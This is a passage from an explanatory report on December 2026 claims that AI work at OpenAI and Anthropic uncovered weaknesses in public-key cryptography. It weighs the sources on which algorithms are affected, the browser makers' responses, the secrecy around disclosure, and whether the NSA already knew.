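Critics accused Prince of scaremongering. Landymore (2026) noted in the Futurism article *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”* that Cloudflare's shares rose 15% on 3 December and that the company has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022. Prince therefore had a commercial reason to alarm people, though the share rise doesn't show that he meant to. Some evidence also suggests that he was sincere. bloomingbit reports that Cloudflare brought forward its target for moving all its products and internal systems to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027, and a company would be unlikely to take on that much work just to support a few posts.

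The evidence on the other side is a Financial Times report of 3 December. According to bloomingbit, a South Korean digital-asset news service, the report cited two people familiar with the matter who said the findings OpenAI and Anthropic shared with the US government did not compromise RSA-2048. Reuters also cited the Financial Times that week, but only for the names of the two companies. The RSA claim therefore depends on two anonymous people and a smaller outlet's summary of what they told the newspaper.

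The claim is more credible than that suggests, because the newspaper's sources also correctly attributed the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic two days before the companies came forward. Officials had not made that information public. This isn't conclusive, since anyone guessing the companies would probably have started with those two. The sources may also have worked for the government or one of the companies, and both had reason to reassure the public.

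If the claim is true, 3072-bit keys should be safe too, because larger keys are harder to factor. But "did not compromise" might mean only that nobody can break RSA-2048 in practice, in which case RSA-2048 could still have lost a few bits of security.

The British government's comments don't settle the question. Ollie Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "related to other algorithms in use, currently in use", Martin reports. He seems to have meant algorithms other than the lattice methods in Anthropic's published papers, so RSA and elliptic curves both remain possible.

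Prince and the Financial Times don't necessarily contradict each other. Prince may have been giving general advice, while the newspaper's sources made a narrower statement about one key size. Since Prince has retreated and the NSA still accepts RSA-3072, RSA-2048 is probably not broken in practice. A smaller loss of strength is still possible, as is a finding that affects only shorter keys.

Financial markets reacted more strongly than this evidence justifies. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% after Prince's posts, from about $59,300 to about $50,900, according to Torpey. The fall is not evidence that traders knew which method was weak, even though Bitcoin uses elliptic curves rather than RSA. As bloomingbit points out, there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to derive a bitcoin wallet's private key.

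### Who made the discoveries

This question is settled. Until 5 December, the Financial Times was the only public source for naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company had replied when Reuters asked about the affected algorithms. Their silence was poor evidence, because companies bound by an agreement with the government would have stayed quiet whether or not the newspaper was right. They confirmed the report in a joint statement the next day.

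The government has since publicly endorsed that statement. Caputo and colleagues report that the White House promoted it on X alongside a statement from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton wrote that it was "critical" for frontier model companies to act responsibly and described their cooperation with the government as essential to national security. He did not discuss the findings themselves. But the White House would hardly have promoted the companies' account if they had taken credit for someone else's discovery.

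News reports differ over how much of the work the AI did. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, credits the models in its headline and opening sentence. The companies credited their researchers, in wording that could describe either a model that produced the whole attack from a short prompt or a mathematician who used a model as an assistant. The difference affects how soon other people could repeat the discovery. If the model did most of the work, anyone with a comparable model might manage it, but if the discovery depended on an unusually skilled researcher, fewer groups could.

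The companies also haven't said they were the only ones to report discoveries. They wrote that the government "referred to these discoveries" on 2 December, which doesn't rule out a report from another developer.

### How practical an attack is

In a joint statement quoted by Schneier, the agencies say that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In the next sentence, they refer to the "rapid evolution" of AI and call on industry and government to upgrade their systems "expeditiously". They were describing the situation on 2 December and did not expect it to last.

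Other officials have also been reassuring about the present. Whitehouse told reporters that people "should not worry about their bank account security". The unnamed US official who told Caputo and colleagues that nobody was draining bank accounts added that terrible scenarios were even less likely "as long as the private sector and the government work together". This reassurance is slightly odd because it makes safety depend partly on continued cooperation, not just on the difficulty of the attack. It would make sense if secrecy were the main protection, but the official may only have been praising the companies.

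Unconfirmed figures for the cost of an attack are circulating, but no agency or company has endorsed any of them.

The deadlines that companies have set give a rough idea of how worried they are. Google allowed a little over three months for one kind of key. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare sometime that year. If these companies thought criminals could already forge signatures or read ordinary traffic, they would presumably be acting within days, as browser makers can when an authority's key leaks. But they would have little reason to bring their plans forward by years for a weakness they considered purely theoretical. Their dates fit an attack that is currently too expensive or too closely guarded to use widely, but might not stay that way for long.

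But the dates may reflect how fast engineers can work rather than when anyone expects an attack, because replacing cryptography in a large company takes months however serious the danger is. Governments that know about the finding have also kept longer deadlines, which run to the start of 2031 according to the Associated Press report on ABC News.

Chrome's rule is also consistent with an attack that takes so many resources that it can break only a few keys. Google will reject P-256 in certificate authorities but not in individual sites, although it "strongly" encourages sites to change their own keys. Avesta Hojjati of Netwrix told Reuters that a single authority's key "can affect millions of sites", and that the search engine CTLogs.dev tracks more than 60 authorities using P-256. An attacker who could break only one or two keys would choose an authority's, so it would make sense to protect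 those first. That would make sense even if Google knew nothing about the attack, because there are far fewer authorities than sites and they are always the most valuable targets.

Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, thought the browser makers were moving quickly but saw no sign that web security was about to fail. He told Reuters that nothing they had done suggested they thought P-256 was breakable in practice. Like Valsorda, he was interpreting public decisions, and he did not say that P-256 was secure.

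Prince's posts offer some support for Valsorda's inference that the attack is classical. He wrote that "post-AI" might be a better name than "post-quantum" for the new standards (Robinson, *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*, Newsweek). He would have had little reason to suggest that if he had just learned of an attack that needed a quantum computer. The support is weaker because he had told Fortune much the same thing about AI the day before the advisory. He may have been repeating a general opinion, and nobody has said when Cloudflare received its briefing.

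The table lists the main claims and the kind of source behind each. "First-hand" means the source made the discovery or received the companies' reports.

| Claim | Source and kind | Does the source claim a briefing or first-hand knowledge? | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 is "broken" | Schneier's unnamed source, in Martin (anonymous, second-hand) | Not stated | The NSA or either company naming the affected algorithms |
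| Chrome should stop trusting P-256 authorities | Google, 3 December (company decision) | Not stated | As evidence about P-256: Google explaining why it chose that curve and spared RSA-2048 |
| Firefox should move away from P-256 | Mozilla, on AsiaOne (company decision) | No; it says it has no inside information | Mozilla can't confirm anything about the finding unless it learns more |
| The talk about P-256 is "Chinese whispers" | Back, in Martin (named expert's inference) | Not stated | Publication of a finding that leaves P-256 at full strength would support him |
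| Assume RSA and elliptic curves are affected | Prince, in Torpey (named executive; later softened) | Yes, a briefing | Prince saying whether he was describing the finding or giving general advice |
| RSA-2048 is not compromised | Two people cited by the Financial Times, in bloomingbit (anonymous, second-hand) | "Familiar with the matter" | An official statement on RSA, or NIST's revised schedule for retiring it |
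| Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December (official company statement) | Yes, first-hand | Already confirmed; a fuller account would show how much the models did |
| There is no "immediate and widespread threat" | ONCD, NSA, and CISA, in Matishak and Martin (official statement) | Yes, first-hand | A published attack cost that outside experts can check; widespread attacks on real keys would refute it |
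| Browser makers' decisions don't indicate a practical break of P-256 | Kobeissi, on AsiaOne (named expert's inference) | Not stated | Google or Mozilla cutting off P-256 sooner, or extending the ban to sites' own keys, would count against it |

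## Why the details are withheld, and whether the NSA already knew

Anthropic, OpenAI or the NSA could end most of these disputes by naming the affected algorithms, but as of 6 December none had explained at any length why they would not. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only that they had consulted the government on disclosure "while emphasizing the need to move responsibly and quickly". Outsiders have therefore done most of the arguing about whether the secrecy is justified.

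### The case for withholding the details

A researcher who finds an ordinary software bug usually tells the vendor privately, waits a few weeks or months for a patch, and then publishes. This works because most users can install a patch quickly. No patch can fix a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics, so every owner of an affected system has to replace the algorithm. The NSA estimates that this often takes 20 years across the most sensitive government networks. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods now, a well-equipped attacker could start work the same week, while most defenders would still be compiling their inventories. The attacker could also try the method on recorded traffic, which no later migration can protect.

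This is a stronger argument for withholding the method than for withholding the algorithm's name. An official could name the weakened algorithm without explaining how it was weakened, and administrators would then know which keys to replace first. The name might still help attackers, since people search harder for a solution once they know there is one. But thousands of people have already read Valsorda's case against P-256. Withholding the name protects little if he is right, although if he is wrong, the government can't correct him without narrowing the search for everyone else.

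Caputo and colleagues describe the government's problem as how to warn the public "without fueling panic or helping adversaries". At least until 5 December, the agencies seem to have worried more about helping adversaries than about fueling panic.

### Soghoian's objections

Soghoian wrote on 4 December that the people who know the details are, "as I understand it, sworn to secrecy". He doesn't say who told him this or whether the promise is legally binding. He thinks anyone who broke it would risk losing access to information about the most important event of their career. Matthew Prince's remark that Cloudflare could not share everything yet is consistent with a promise of secrecy.

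If Soghoian is right, the people best able to correct rumors can't speak. The experts who did speak that week were mostly interpreting documents or, in Schneier's case, passing on a tip from an unnamed source. Johnson described an "information vacuum" that people filled with "increasingly dire speculation", including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Shostack complained of "breathless stories" in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

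Soghoian worries most about what frightened organizations will do next. He compares the likely result to the late-1990s effort to fix software that could not handle the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. He mentions a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration, where he says network changes caused havoc. He doesn't cite an outage caused by the advisory, but his concern is reasonable. The Trail of Bits guide and Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute both warned of similar mistakes.

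More facts would not necessarily have calmed people. If a rich government can already break a few selected keys, saying so on 2 December might have caused a worse panic. But the companies' statement of 5 December included several facts that helped defenders and gave attackers very little, including that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the lattice papers were a separate matter. The agencies could have said both three days earlier. They may have had a good reason to withhold the companies' names, since naming them could attract foreign spies, but it is hard to see what the agencies gained by letting people wonder whether the replacement standards were broken.

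Soghoian also objects that the public has to rely on the NSA for technical guidance. He says much of the cryptographic community views the agency "as a malicious actor", and points to the documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed the NSA putting backdoors into hardware and standards.

Independent cryptographers also recommend adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so this distrust matters less for that advice than for claims outsiders can't check, such as the assessment that there is no "immediate and widespread threat". While the companies withhold the dates, outsiders also can't verify their claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly", or how long the government then took to warn anyone.

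### Stopping the research

Some of the secrecy concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet. On 30 November, two days before the advisory, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. In the passages int08h quotes, he told them to "tread carefully" because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

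According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), the reporters had seen an internal message. Chen also wanted any such work to stay "need-to-know", which suggests he expected some of it to continue in a smaller group. OpenAI declined to comment and had not publicly confirmed the instruction.

Five days later OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement defending research of this kind. They wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement does not directly contradict a pause at OpenAI, since a company can test each new model before release and still forbid most of its staff to look for attacks. But Goldwasser's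 argument counts against a long pause at OpenAI as much as against one imposed by a government.

The government may be planning something more formal. On Sunday 6 December Reuters reported, in a story that ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions. The story relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarizes the proposals, which the NSA had already shared with AI companies:

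- People in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need US security clearances.
- Commercial users of AI would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

The same two people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google had nearly stopped its work in November. If that is accurate, the NSA was worried enough to intervene at least a month before it warned the public. This doesn't show that the agency had the undisclosed finding by October, because it could have been reacting to the general progress of the models. Anthropic did publish the lattice papers on 30 November, but it could have finished that research before the pause.

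Wang guessed on 4 December that a Chinese model would take between a few months and a year to find whatever the American companies had found, which would limit how much time a pause could gain. Researchers at two companies made their discoveries separately and "in recent months", and may have found the same weakness, so there is good reason to expect a third group to find it too. int08h expects any pause to be temporary and is more concerned about the rules that will follow it, for which there are discouraging precedents. In the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication, and in the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Constantin (2026) states the obvious objection in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs*: "No way to maintain a monopoly over math".

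Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their migration by the middle of 2027, so even a delay of about six months could protect them and others moving at that speed. It would do little for a federal agency working toward 2030, and nothing for a device whose firmware checks can't be changed. Secrecy about the method therefore makes the most sense for the next few months, and less sense each month after that.

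### What the NSA did in 2015

The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into other people's, and seeing new attacks first would help it do both. Some people therefore ask whether it already knew about the weaknesses. Soghoian calls this "the question underneath all of this" and says that only people with access to classified information can answer it.

Outsiders have very little evidence about whether the NSA already knew. According to Soghoian, the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, but the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Snowden's documents contained very little about codebreaking. Such knowledge would be among the NSA's best-kept secrets, so the lack of public evidence that it knew is only weak evidence that it didn't.

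The theories start from August 2015, when the NSA dropped P-256 and announced its post-quantum plans. Wang quotes Koblitz and Menezes, who wrote in their analysis of the agency's possible motives that P-256 had "mysteriously vanished".

Wang, who claims no inside knowledge, suspects that the NSA has known since 2015 or earlier about a weakness that made 256-bit curves expensive but feasible to attack, and that AI has now rediscovered it. On this view, the agency stayed silent while the secret helped it spy on others, and spoke up once AI models could find the weakness too. If so, the United States and its closest intelligence partners may have been able to decrypt selected recordings of internet traffic for years. Citing a LinkedIn post, Wang says Menezes suspects the same, but doesn't give Menezes's reasons.

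His best clue is an imbalance in the 2015 list. The NSA had just dropped P-256, an elliptic curve with 128 bits of security, and now required curves with 192 bits, but it accepted RSA and Diffie-Hellman keys with only 128 bits.

There is an ordinary explanation. When the NSA abolished the lower tier of its old list, it kept the curve it already required for the higher one. It allowed RSA again to accommodate old equipment, explaining in a passage Wang quotes that some legacy systems "will be around for much longer than we had planned". By NIST's estimates, an RSA key as strong as P-384 would need about 7,680 bits, and much of that equipment would have had trouble handling keys that long.

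Wang also finds it suspicious that the NSA told vendors who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to avoid "making a significant expenditure" on them and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. The agency cited progress in quantum computing. Wang replies that a quantum computer would break RSA and Diffie-Hellman too, so the "only explanation" for keeping them is that something about elliptic curves in particular worried the NSA.

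There are other explanations. The NSA was telling vendors to skip an upgrade, so it had to let them keep using what they already had, which was RSA. The advice also spared people from paying for two migrations. And Wang himself mentions that breaking elliptic curves should take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA. He dismisses this because neither was close to possible in 2015, but the NSA was writing requirements for equipment that would stay in use for 30 years.

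Wang also sees a clue in the NSA's long opposition to hybrids. Combining an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method adds little if you know the curve is weak, and he thinks this may be why the agency resisted. He acknowledges that the NSA could have opposed hybrids using X25519 and allowed those using P-384, but suggests it may have been afraid of leaking too much. That makes the theory hard to test, because it fits whatever the NSA did. Valsorda, by contrast, took the agency's change of position in December as a sign that its stated reasons had been sincere.

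Wang adds that NIST announced plans in 2017 to standardize Curve25519 and that nothing came of them. That is at best half right, since NIST's specifications now include Ed25519.

No public evidence shows whether the NSA had found a weakness in P-256 by 2015. It would have published much the same list that year if it had only been tidying its rules. The innocent explanations account for each clue without assuming that the agency kept a secret for eleven years. That is a reason to prefer them, but not a strong one, because keeping such secrets is part of the agency's job.

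### The seed numbers

The designers of the US standard curves, including P-256, generated them from "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that led to curves it could secretly break, but that has recently become much harder to believe.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, which Anthropic published on 16 October 2026, reports that one of the company's internal models worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. An ordinary random number generator had produced them, using a clock for its starting value. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from one. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

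The result makes a deliberate backdoor in P-256 much less plausible, but it has no bearing on Wang's suspicion that the NSA discovered an existing weakness. The agency could have generated the curve honestly in the 1990s and learned later that all curves of that size were weaker than anyone had thought. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they found "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, which would fit a natural flaw in elliptic curves or in some other method.

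### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

If the NSA did know, somebody decided not to tell the public. The US government has a procedure for such decisions, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a security flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, officials from several departments weigh getting it fixed against keeping it for espionage or law enforcement. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, departments such as Commerce and the Treasury take part, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

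Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and that it "probably doesn't even apply" to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He gives Heartbleed as an example of the kind of flaw people usually have in mind. This bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, became public in April 2014 and let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

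Unlike Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's developers could fix once they heard about it, a mathematical weakness has no vendor to notify. Inside the NSA, it would belong with the codebreaking successes that Soghoian calls the agency's "crown jewels". If he is right about the limits of the process, the NSA could have kept such a weakness to itself without asking the departments that would have argued for disclosure. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say, because such a secret can impose huge costs on everyone else. Companies believed they had many more years to migrate, and an earlier warning would have let them do it without rushing.

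The December discoveries are a different case, because private companies made them and then consulted the government about what to say. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said whether the decision went through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or which officials took part in it. If the NSA does get to see future findings first, the same uncertainty will apply to weaknesses the public hasn't heard about.
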